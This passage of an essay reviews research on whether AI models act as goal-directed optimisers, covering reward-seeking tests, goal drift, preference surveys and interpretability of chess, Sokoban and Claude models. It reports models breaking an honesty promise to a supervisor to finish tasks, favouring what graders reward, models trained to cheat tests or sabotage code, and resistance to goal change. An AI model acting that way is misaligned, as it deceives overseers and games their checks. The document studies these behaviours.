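In another experiment, they trained networks of various sizes to imitate an optimiser, a short program that searched for the lowest point of a mathematical function by repeatedly stepping in the steepest downward direction. Each network learned to predict the program's next step from its current position, writing the answer digit by digit. The networks then had to search for the lowest point using their own predictions. Larger networks did better, but bias fell much faster than variance as size increased, meaning that the networks learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to keep moving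 towards it over many steps.

This result fits the commenter's suggestion that parts of goal pursuit may develop at different speeds. However, the networks had trained only on the program's paths, so they lacked the practice in recovering from their own mistakes that reinforcement learning gives a model.

Hägele and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. A language model moves through a vast space of possible states as it writes, and almost none of the ways of moving through that space optimise one fixed objective. This is true, but almost none of them produce correct proofs either, and developers have trained models to write correct proofs. The argument doesn't show how strongly training selects for optimisers.

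The measure can also give an accurate system a worse score than an inaccurate one. Suppose two models each answer a two-option question ten times, and one is right nine times and the other once. If we score the answers by squared error, as Hägele and colleagues did in one version of the measure, the accurate model has an incoherence of 0.9 and the inaccurate one 0.1. The accurate model's average answer is nearly right, so almost all of its error counts as scatter. This could explain part of the rise in incoherence on hard questions, where larger models may go from usually wrong to sometimes right.

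The findings are also limited to tasks where, in the researchers' view, training had rewarded roughly what developers wanted. They point out that where training rewards the wrong thing, a more capable model won't necessarily correct the resulting bias, which could come to dominate as its other errors disappear. High incoherence on science questions is therefore weak evidence about whether a model would steadily pursue a wrong goal that its training had rewarded.

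Some incoherence is also easy to remove. When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers to a question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and the bias stayed the same. In the first example above, averaging three answers would cut the variance from 0.03 to 0.01 and the incoherence from 0.25 to 0.1. An agent that has already deleted a file or sent an email can't average over several attempts, so Hägele and colleagues expect inconsistency to remain a problem when AI acts in the world.

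### Consistent answers about preferences

Studies of models' stated preferences point in the opposite direction. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 language models which of two events they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer, and swapped the order of the options in case a model favoured whichever came first.

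They then looked for utilities that would fit each model's choices. Because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, they gave each event a bell curve of possible utilities, with an average μ and a variance σ²:

probability of choosing x over y = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the parrot has an average utility of 1, a goldfish has an average of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), so the model should choose the parrot about 84% of the time.

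Larger models made choices that fitted a utility function better. They also had fewer of the circular preferences that make an agent vulnerable to a money pump. A model that answered at random would have circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three events, but the largest models had them in less than 1%. When the options were gambles, larger models came closer to valuing each gamble at the average utility of its possible results, as a maximiser of expected utility would.

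Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models also gave lower ratings to futures in which their strong preferences had reversed. This resembles Bostrom's argument that agents have reason to preserve their goals, but Mazeika and colleagues did not take the finding as evidence that today's models actively resist changes to their preferences.

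The format of the questions makes these results hard to interpret. A model that can answer only "A" or "B" cannot express a preferential gap, like the one in the choice between a Fabergé egg and a wedding album. Mazeika and colleagues treated more decisive answers as a sign that larger models' preferences were becoming complete. But a model could give the same answer every time because the format requires an answer. A better test would make one option slightly more attractive and check whether the model then consistently chose it, as it should if it had been indifferent.

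It is also unclear whose preferences the answers express. Models' utilities became more similar as the models became more capable, probably because they had learned from much of the same text. A model could have picked up a consistent set of opinions from that text, or learned to play a character who holds them, without using those opinions to decide what to do. Mazeika and colleagues partly tested this by asking open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility just over 60% of the time. But the test compared the models' answers only with their other answers, not with their actions.

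Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether a model's preferences affect its work. They first repeated the survey with seven models, and the fitted utilities predicted about 94% of the choices set aside for checking. The models then wrote essays, translations, summaries of grant proposals and reports on computer failures for an imaginary competition. The prompt promised that if an entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked high in one version and low in the other. A panel of three language models compared the entries without seeing the promises.

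The researchers also made other changes to the prompt, to check that the models could improve their work and that the judges would notice.

| Change to the prompt | Comparison | How often the changed version won |
|---|---|---|
| Offer an outcome the model ranked high | An outcome it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Add a plea for effort | No plea | 76.8% |
| Call the model "world-class" | Call it "skilled" | 61.2% |
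| Offer to fund something harmful | No sponsor | 40.5% |

The 51.2% is so close to half that chance could easily explain it, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear effect. If the judges had been unable to recognise good work, the figures in the other rows would have been close to half too. The models did take some account of consequences, since their work was worse when success would fund something harmful.

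Even so, preferences had a fairly limited chance to affect the results of the experiment. In three of the four sets of outcomes, the choice was between saving different people or animals, so even an outcome that a model ranked low was usually a good one. A doctor may privately prefer to save one of two patients and still treat both as carefully as she can. Zhou and Ackerman also discuss a study by Slama and colleagues, which found that models' donation advice and refusals matched their preferences, but that these preferences had mixed effects or none on task performance. Stated preferences may therefore affect what a model recommends without affecting how hard it works.

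### Working for the grader

If a goal steers a system's behaviour, changing the system's beliefs about how to achieve that goal should change what it does. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses this to test whether models seek reward. The paper calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that the model represents the process that grades it and acts on what it believes that process rewards.

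Reward-seeking is hard to detect because developers try to reward what they want, so a model that seeks a high grade and a model that tries to do what its developers intend usually behave the same way. To tell them apart, the researchers took two copies of a model and continued training each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. In the other set, these preferences are swapped.

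Training on documents is meant to change what the model treats as true before the test begins. The researchers could instead have stated the grader's preference in the prompt, but a capable model might not have accepted the statement, or might have inferred that it was being tested and done whatever would make it look good.

The two copies were versions of OpenAI's o3 from an early and a late stage of the same training run, which was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. Both then faced a programming task in which the model had explicitly promised a supervisor to be honest and could finish only by breaking that promise. Each percentage below comes from about 300 attempts.

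| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before this extra training, the late version already broke its promise at a rate close to the 87% in the table. It became honest after training on documents in which the grader rewarded honesty, even though in the same documents OpenAI's leadership preferred it to finish the task.

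This design avoids part of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of telling preferences from mistakes. A model that broke promises through carelessness would break them about equally often in both copies. The researchers also named the goal in advance, so they weren't fitting it to behaviour they had already seen.

They found a similar trend in choices unrelated to honesty. They invented documents in which the grader and the users, or the grader and the developers, preferred different code styles, such as single or double quotation marks. Later versions of o3 increasingly sided with the grader, on average across 14 programming tests. When the documents instead described two authorities other than the grader who disagreed, the model's choices changed comparatively little over the run. So the late version had not simply become more responsive to every preference it read about.

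In a separate experiment, the researchers compared OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b with a version that others had trained to cheat on tests. Changing the model's beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour towards the grader by 33 percentage points on average in the original and by 86 points in the version trained to cheat.

Reward hacking, which means earning reward through actions the designers did not intend, is still different from reward seeking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a boat in a video game that spins in circles because this happens to earn points. The boat is reward-hacking, but it has no concept of a grader and so can't be reward-seeking. A model that considers cheating on a programming test, but decides against it because the grader would probably notice, is seeking reward without hacking it. In the example of the online shop, an assistant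 of this kind might correct the rounding error for the sake of its grade, and nobody could tell its motive from the code alone.

A model that represents what its grader rewards, and acts on it, has a represented standard, which is part of what the structural sense of "optimiser" requires. But the experiment doesn't show whether the model compares several plans against that standard or directly produces the kind of response graders tend to reward. Højmark and colleagues also stress that reward-seeking may depend on context. It could occur in programming tasks that resemble the model's training but not in ordinary conversation.

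The strength of the trend varied from test to test, and it may not occur in every model. When vigji repeated the experiment for a course project, using versions of Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning, reward-seeking did not increase in the same way. The project was too small to be strong evidence against the o3 result, but it is a reason not to assume that reinforcement learning always has this effect.

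The variety of the training tasks may matter, since reward-seeking comes to dominate in the toy model in *Physics of RL* if the tasks are varied enough. If OpenAI trained o3 on more varied tasks than Olmo 3's developers used, this could explain why the results differ. But the two models differ in many other ways, so a proper test would change only how varied the training tasks are. Researchers could then use Apollo Research's framework for measuring why traits spread to see how much difference the variety made.

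If OpenAI trained o3 on more varied tasks than Olmo 3's developers used, this could explain why the results differ. But the two models differ in many other ways, so a proper test would have to vary only the training tasks.

### Keeping a goal under pressure

Soares expects that a system that can finish long tasks will return to the same target after each setback. In tests of "goal drift", researchers give an agent a goal and check whether it is still pursuing that goal many steps later.

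In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents kept to their assigned goals in a simulated stock market. For example, an agent might be instructed to maximise profit while receiving news and messages from people connected to the company that favoured cutting emissions instead. All the agents drifted from their goals to some extent, but the more capable ones generally drifted less.

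Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models, using this measure:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that serve the goal − money in stocks that don't) / total budget

If an agent is supposed to maximise profit but puts 80 of its 100 units of money into the profitable stocks and 20 into the low-emission ones, its drift is 0.2. The older model GPT-4o-mini drifted considerably. All the newer models kept their drift at or very near zero for 30 steps, as we should expect if AI systems are becoming more like optimisers in the behavioural sense.

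The newer models did worse when they took over from an agent that had already drifted. Menon and colleagues let GPT-4o-mini run for 30 steps, then gave its whole record to another model, which had the same instructions and ten steps to correct the drift. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted even further. Versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before acting seemed to identify the right goal but had trouble pursuing it. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 reliably returned to it.

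A test with a planned change of goal had similar results. The agent had instructions to cut emissions until it passed a threshold and then switch to maximising profit. The models continued from a long record in which GPT-4o-mini had failed to switch properly. Most of them correctly identified maximising profit as the current goal. They put each quarter's new money into profitable stocks but didn't sell the low-emission stocks they already held. Only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero drift within ten steps.

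These agents were better at understanding a goal than at pursuing it, much like the networks that learned where the bottom of the valley was before they could reliably get there. Unclear instructions may explain some of the failures. GPT-5-mini drifted in one version of the experiment, but not when the instructions specified that the budget included stocks it already held.

Arike and colleagues had traced drift in the older models mainly to pattern-matching, in which an agent continues whatever pattern it finds in the record. The persona theory would predict this too. A record of 30 steps is evidence about what sort of investor the model is playing, and a model that stays in character will continue that investor's mistakes. By contrast, a capable optimiser with a firm goal of maximising profit would try to fix the portfolio it had inherited.

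Steadiness is an imperfect sign of an optimiser, however. In a further test, Menon and colleagues rewrote an agent's instructions after 15 steps, telling it to cut emissions instead of maximising profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, while Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 went on maximising profit. These two may have kept to the original goal despite the new instructions, or failed to detect the new instructions among so many old messages. The models that switched were steady in a different way, since they kept following their current instructions.

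All these goals came from the instructions, so the tests measure how well an agent keeps an assigned goal, not whether it has goals of its own. Each trading experiment also had only ten runs. When Menon and colleagues moved the test to a simulated emergency room, inheriting another agent's record had quite different effects, so the trading results may not apply widely.

### How the results fit together

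These findings can all be true of the same system. Suppose a company uses an AI agent to place 10,000 orders for parts. On each order the agent misjudges the price by £1, too high as often as too low. It also consistently prefers one supplier, which adds 10p to the cost of every order. The variance is 1 and the squared bias is 0.01, so the incoherence of a single order is 0.99, and someone who examined the orders one at a time would see almost nothing but noise.

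Over all 10,000 orders, however, the misjudgements mostly cancel out and typically leave a gain or loss of about £100. The preference for the supplier doesn't cancel out, so it costs £1,000 in total. If we measure the total instead of a single order, the incoherence is only about 0.01. An agent can therefore make very inconsistent errors and still have a goal that determines most of its effect on the world.

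The calculation assumes that one misjudgement doesn't affect the next, but in other tasks mistakes build on one another. A wrong assumption early in a long program can spoil everything that depends on it, and later mistakes are unlikely to cancel it out. A weak preference would then be much harder to notice and would have less influence on the result. So we need to know what kind of task a system is doing before we can infer much from its incoherence.

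Consistent answers to survey questions can mislead in the other direction. The purchasing agent might say that it prefers small suppliers, and rank 500 of them without any circular preferences, while placing orders with a formula that ignores supplier size. Its stated preferences would satisfy a coherence theorem, but the company could not learn from them where its money was going.

The company could find out what steers the agent by changing something that matters only to a particular goal. If it convinced the agent that the favoured supplier had a new owner, and the agent then moved its orders elsewhere, the agent had probably been favouring the old owner rather than the parts. Højmark and colleagues ran a similar test by changing a model's beliefs about the grader. Their result is the best evidence among these experiments that training can make a model more goal-directed, though it concerns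 one goal and a training run without the safety training that developers normally add.

So far, the evidence mostly supports the commenter's suspicion that scientific ability and coherent goals can develop at different speeds. Models have become better at sticking to assigned goals, and at least one came to give more weight to its grades, but they still adopt other agents' mistakes and answer hard questions inconsistently. Yet AI has already solved mathematical problems that people could not.

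Mathematics may require unusually little steadiness. If each attempt at a proof has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, 500 attempts have a better than 99% chance of producing at least one correct proof. A computer can check the proofs and discard the failures, so it doesn't matter if each failed attempt goes wrong in a different way. Nobody can run a six-month laboratory project 500 times and keep the best result. If Soares is right about long tasks, agents that can reliably finish such projects should be much better than the trading agents were at taking over somebody else's half-finished work.

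## What researchers have found inside trained networks

Researchers can't tell from behavioural experiments, such as the one on o3 and its grader, whether a model compares several plans before choosing one. They have to look inside the network.

An optimiser in the structural sense must generate candidate plans, predict each plan's result, evaluate those results against a represented objective, and choose a plan based on the evaluation. Researchers have found some parts of this process in several networks, but it is harder to tell how much of a network's computation they account for.

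### Reading activations and changing them

A network processes its input in a series of layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers, called activations, and passes a new list to the next. After training, the weights stay the same for every input but the activations differ, so anything the network computes about a particular input must be in its activations.

Probing is one way to find out what information a network's activations contain. Researchers run the network on thousands of inputs, record the activations, and train a small separate program, the probe, to predict something from them, such as the move a chess network will play on the turn after this one. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, the activations contain that information. But a powerful probe might compute the answer itself, so researchers keep probes simple and compare them with probes trained on the raw input or on a network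 with random weights.

A successful probe still doesn't show that the network uses the information. A scoreboard accurately records a football match, but changing its numbers doesn't change the match. Researchers therefore also alter activations while the network is running and check whether its output changes as expected. These interventions include setting an activation to zero, copying in activations from a different input, and "steering" the network by adding a pattern that represents some concept. *Where's the Plan?* (2026), which looks for planning in language models, treats evidence from both probes and interventions as necessary.

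### Look-ahead in a chess network

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a program that searches through possible continuations. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network on its own. The network receives a position and gives a probability for every legal move after one pass through 15 layers, so any look-ahead has to happen inside it.

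The researchers selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not, since simple heuristics were less likely to solve these. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If we count each player's turn as a move, the rook's move is the third.

The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares. For each puzzle, the researchers altered the position slightly, in a way that strongly affected which move the network preferred. They then ran the network on the original position, but replaced the activations for one square with those from the altered position. In the middle layers, the square where the third move would land was unusually important. Replacing its activations in layer 10 reduced the odds of the correct move, on average, by as much as a fall in probability from 50%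 to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the square where the first move lands, the most important of the other squares had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to only 37%.

Information about the third move can affect the choice of the first only if it reaches the part of the network that represents the first. Jenner and colleagues found a component that often carries it there. They set one number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this did at least as much damage as a fall from 50% to 18% in the probability the network gives the correct move. They also trained a probe that identified the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

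This is good evidence that the network represents a future move and uses it. But Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares several. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that it considers alternatives and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How far ahead it looks depends heavily on the position.

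The network may find the right move but not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, the winning move ranked first in a middle layer but no longer did by the end. Their filters yielded 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and 23,601 solved ones. Look-ahead seemed to work much the same way in both groups.

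The last layers increasingly favoured safe play, but 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles required a sacrifice. When the researchers steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. The training targets did not reward this caution, since the search that produces them would have put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the correct move in these puzzles.

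The network has a second output, which estimates the chance of winning from a given position. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, this estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move the network played. An optimiser in the strict structural sense would have played the move with the higher estimate. This network could look ahead and evaluate positions, but heuristics sometimes determined its move.

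In 2024 Ruoss and colleagues trained another network to play chess without a search program, and it arguably approached grandmaster level. Jenner and colleagues point out that this network is similar to Leela's in design and strength, so it may also have learned to look ahead. Its results therefore don't show that heuristics alone are enough for very strong play, since a network that runs without a search program may still search internally.

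### Routes in a box-pushing game

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze but can't pull them, so one careless push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that learned the game by reinforcement learning, without a built-in planner or model of the game. They said an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is guided by them when it acts. This is close to the structural definition of an optimiser.

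The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction, if any, in which the agent would next push a box off it. When drawn on the board as arrows, these predictions tended to form connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before it began.

They then changed the plans. They designed levels with a short and a long route for the agent to reach the boxes, and the agent normally took the short one. They added the pattern for "never" to squares along the short route and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. When they did this in the network's third layer, the agent took the long route and solved the level 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for random patterns of similar strength. In levels where they tried to change a box's route instead, the figures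 were 80.6% and 4.1%.

The evidence that the agent evaluates plans was weaker, because it came from examples. In some, the agent seemed to start with an attractive route, find it blocked, and replace it with a longer one.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how this happens in another network of the same design. The network stores its plan in channels, each of which is a grid with one number for every square of the board. A high number in a "right" channel means that the agent intends to push a box right from that square. The network builds a plan roughly as follows:

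1. It marks the first few squares of possible routes next to the boxes and targets.
2. It extends these routes square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it.
4. If two routes lead in different directions from the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

In one level, a box could reach its target by going down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes appeared at first with similar strength, but one soon eliminated the other. When the researchers removed the connections between the two directions, both routes remained active.

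They also measured how much the agent depends on these channels by erasing what some of them had stored from earlier steps.

| Channels erased | Drop in the share of levels solved |
|---|---|
| All 59 that store routes | 57.6% |
| 37 of those 59, chosen at random | 41.3% |
| The 37 that do not store routes | 10.5% |

Taufeeque and colleagues concluded that the agent is a "mesa-optimizer", Hubinger and colleagues' term for an optimiser produced by training. The network represents candidate routes and, to some extent, what each push will do, and it has a way to choose the stronger route. It is less clear that it scores routes against an objective. In training, every step slightly reduced the agent's reward, yet the strength of a route doesn't represent its length. The network usually chooses short routes because the parts growing from the box and the target meet sooner. The researchers used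 this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

The agent therefore meets the structural definition only if a preference built into the timing of a process counts as a represented objective. On a generous reading it does, and the agent is an optimiser whose goals concern only a small board.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Language models are harder to study because they are much larger and do many more things. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. They built a more readable approximation of part of the network out of 30 million "features". Each feature is active on relatively few inputs and often corresponds to a recognisable concept. The researchers used the approximation to form hypotheses, then tested them by intervening on Claude itself.

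In one test, Claude had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before Claude wrote the first word of that line, although a model that produces one word at a time could have selected a rhyme only at the end. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude often ended the line with "habit" instead, and the words leading up to it changed as well.

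The researchers also added the feature for "rabbit" or "green" to a random sample of 25 poems, and Claude ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, either because Claude doesn't always plan or because their method missed some plans.

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) looked for the same ability in 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. They averaged each model's activations over 85 first lines with one rhyme, did the same for another rhyme, and used the difference between the averages to steer the model. Steering at a single point near the end of the first line was enough to change the rhyme at the end of the second. For most models, steered lines had the intended rhyme about as often as unsteered lines rhymed correctly.

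To check whether the earlier words prepared for the rhyme, the researchers removed the last word from second lines the models had written and asked the models for a new one without showing them the first line. Every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance would predict, so the earlier words had made the planned ending more likely.

These models represent a future word and write towards it, and Claude had at least two candidates for that word. But neither study found the model predicting what line each candidate would lead to and scoring the results. Claude could have chosen "rabbit" simply because the word is strongly associated with both the sound of "grab it" and the carrot earlier in the line. The goal also lasts for only one line.

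Models also seem to search their memories. *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (2026) reports one pattern of activations when models explore new areas of a topic and another when they exploit an area they have already found. But a model can search this way without comparing plans for reaching an objective.

### Addition and line breaks

Other abilities involve nothing like a plan. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses two sets of features in parallel. One estimates that the answer is around 92. The other works only on the last digits, and has in effect memorised that a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 gives one ending in 5. Together they give 95. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the last digits and carrying the 1.

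Claude uses the same last-digit feature in places that don't look like arithmetic. For example, the feature helps Claude predict the publication year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal has one volume per year, and the year before the first volume ended in 9, so the year for volume 36 ends in 5, the last digit of 6 + 9. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

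Nikankin and colleagues found in 2025 that networks can do arithmetic with many heuristics instead of one general method. The heuristics work together, and the network has no candidate answers to compare.

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied line breaking in fixed-width text, where a writer has to start a new line when the next word won't fit. People do this by eye. Claude 3.5 Haiku can't see the page, because it receives text as a sequence of tokens, but it learned to break lines in the right places.

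To decide when to start a new line, the network keeps a count of the characters in the current one. It represents the count as a position along a curve that bends through many dimensions, rather than as a single activation that rises steadily. Different features are active along different stretches of the curve, rather like the cells in an animal's brain that are active when the animal is in a particular place. Other parts of the network twist the curve to estimate how much room is left, and a simple rule can then determine whether to start a new line. The researchers confirmed this by intervening in the network, and also found sequences of characters that disrupt the count.

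A programmer would be unlikely to count characters this way, but once people had found the method, they could describe it using existing geometry. The chess ideas that grandmasters learned from AlphaZero were also unfamiliar but understandable.

### How much of a language model does deliberate reasoning use?

These case studies don't measure what share of a model's computation goes into anything like planning. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives a rough indication for newer versions of Claude. For each word in Claude's vocabulary, the researchers found the pattern of activations that makes Claude more likely to say that word later. They call the collection of these patterns the J-space. Only a few dozen of the patterns are strongly active at once, and together they account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity.

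The J-space often contains steps that Claude never writes down. If Claude is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the pattern for "spider" becomes active before Claude answers "8". When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered "6". Replacing a planned rhyme before Claude wrote the line changed the whole line.

They also removed the most active contents of the J-space throughout a text. Claude still wrote fluently, answered multiple-choice questions and found facts in a passage about as well as before. But its score on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero, and it became worse at summaries and rhyming poetry than a much smaller model. In another test, they gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude then identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, but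 when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish.

A fairly small part of Claude's internal activity seems essential for reasoning in several steps, and much of what Claude does happens without it. But reasoning in steps isn't necessarily optimisation. Working out that the animal that spins webs has eight legs requires the intermediate result "spider", though nothing in the example suggests that Claude compared several plans.

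Some of the patterns do resemble aims. In a model that researchers had trained to sabotage code, the J-space contained "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of answers to ordinary programming requests. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that "reward" and "bias" appeared in a model trained to exploit the biases of its graders. This fits the evidence that models can learn to seek reward, and adds to it slightly by locating a concept of reward inside the network. It doesn't show whether the network uses that concept to score alternatives.

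### Sparse autoencoders and what they miss

Much of this research depends on separating a network's activations into parts that people can label. Single activations are usually hard to label because each one helps represent many concepts. A network seems to represent more concepts than a layer has activations, so it spreads each concept over many activations.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this mixing. It learns a large set of directions, or features, and rebuilds each list of activations from just a few of them:

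activations = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ + error

Each d is a direction, and each a measures how strongly that direction is present. For any one input, nearly all the a's are zero. Researchers look at the texts that make a feature active and try to name it, such as "rabbit" or "Texas". The error is whatever the features do not reproduce.

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found that a simple linear formula applied to the original activations predicted about half of this remainder and more than 90% of its size. Random noise could not be predicted this way. Larger autoencoders also mostly had trouble with the same passages as smaller ones. At least part of the remainder therefore has structure that the method misses.

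Researchers usually report how much of the variance in the activations an autoencoder explains. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that this figure can be very misleading. In some models, a few huge activations cause almost all of the variance to lie in one direction, so an autoencoder that reproduces this direction well can explain nearly all of the variance while missing much of the rest. In the open model Qwen-2.5-7B, the autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction. The standard autoencoders they tested missed between 12% and 33% of this remaining variance.

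The huge activations also distort which features seem important. In five of the models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important features had no match in a second autoencoder trained on the same model, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features picked at random. When the researchers removed the main direction before training the autoencoders and added it back afterwards, most of the important features did have a match. The error outside that direction also fell by about a third in Qwen, so some of what had looked mysterious came from the autoencoders and not from the network.

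The unexplained share can also vary within one model. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that it ranged from 6% in the first layer to 53% in layer 22.

Reproducing the activations is only the first step, because people still have to understand the features. In *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), an autoencoder reproduced 99.7% of the variance in a set of activations. The researchers identified 15 features that carried information about names, but these accounted for only 30.7%. It is unclear whether the other features had anything to do with names.

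People also have to work out how the features interact. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried and believe that even their successful examples capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. According to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of that work, it took a few hours of human effort to understand what the method found for a prompt of only tens of words.

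*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes a newer method that puts activations into ordinary language instead of listing features. One copy of a language model turns a set of activations into a written description, and another copy tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Researchers train both copies to make the rebuilt activations as close as possible to the originals. If this succeeds, the description must contain enough information to identify the activations, but it may do so without explaining them, just as a barcode can identify a product without showing what the product is for.

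### Does the remainder support Goertzel?

Goertzel bet that human concepts will not explain most of a superintelligence's internal structure and dynamics. In Qwen-2.5-7B, autoencoders missed a third of the variance outside the main direction, and in the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, about three-quarters of the prompts gave no satisfying result. Neither figure measures how much of a network lies beyond human concepts.

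The character count, for example, is represented along a curve, which a sparse autoencoder splits into many separate features because it looks for straight directions. Someone who saw only the list of features could easily miss the simple idea behind them. Gurnee and colleagues found it by also studying the curve's shape, and they didn't need a new kind of human mind to do so. More of what remains unexplained may turn out to be like this, though nobody knows how much.

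A small remainder wouldn't refute Goertzel either, because an autoencoder could reproduce every activation perfectly using features that no human could interpret. The available methods also favour what people can already describe. Researchers name features by looking for something familiar in the texts that activate them, and the J-space contains only patterns associated with words. Lindsey and colleagues say that their examples are successes and a biased sample. We can't assume that the unexplained parts of a network resemble the explained ones.

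It is also unclear what "most" of a network's structure would mean. A share of the variance depends on the size of the activations, and size can be a poor guide to what they do. The J-space is a small part of Claude's activity, but multi-step reasoning fails without it. In some chess puzzles, one number out of 1.5 million has a large effect on the move.

Whether a network runs a search is also a separate question from whether people can understand it. Claude's method of addition is not an optimiser in the structural sense, yet a child could understand it. Another network might search through plans and score them using an objective that no human could grasp. Finding a search would therefore explain part of how a network works, but a network without one could still be understood.

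All of these networks are also far from superintelligent, and the language models learned largely from human writing, which encourages them to represent human concepts. Learning mostly by reinforcement might encourage this less. There is a little evidence that making a model larger can make its concepts more general. Anthropic found that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. But this compares only two models, both much weaker than today's best.

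Researchers could better test Goertzel's bet by following several generations of models. They could write down how each model does a task, use that explanation to predict the effects of untried interventions, and record how often they were right. If their predictions kept getting worse as the models became more capable, even with better tools and the same effort, Goertzel's bet would look much stronger.

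## What the answer changes for judging danger

In his 2015 review, Goertzel concluded that if we see intelligence as open-ended rather than as optimisation, the dangers of superintelligence "no longer appear to loom so large". He thought Bostrom and Yudkowsky had mistaken problems with one way of building AI, as a reward maximiser, for problems with AI in general.

### What Goertzel's conclusion requires

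Goertzel's best evidence is what Bostrom calls perverse instantiation, in which an AI achieves its stated goal in a way nobody wanted. An AI told to make people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent smiles. If its designers forbid it to interfere with facial muscles, it might stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. Goertzel regards this as a problem for AI systems with explicit utility functions. An AI that absorbed human values by interacting with people would have no such instruction to misread, and he expects a cooperative system to be more open to correction.

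This removes one route to disaster, but his conclusion also requires the other routes to be unlikely, and he leaves several open. He admits that an AI could learn the wrong lessons from people, or behave well only until it was strong enough to stop. He agrees with Bostrom and Yudkowsky that a human-level AI free to modify itself will probably end up with different goals. He also partly agrees that those goals will have little in common with human values, but he doubts that human extinction would be the likely result.

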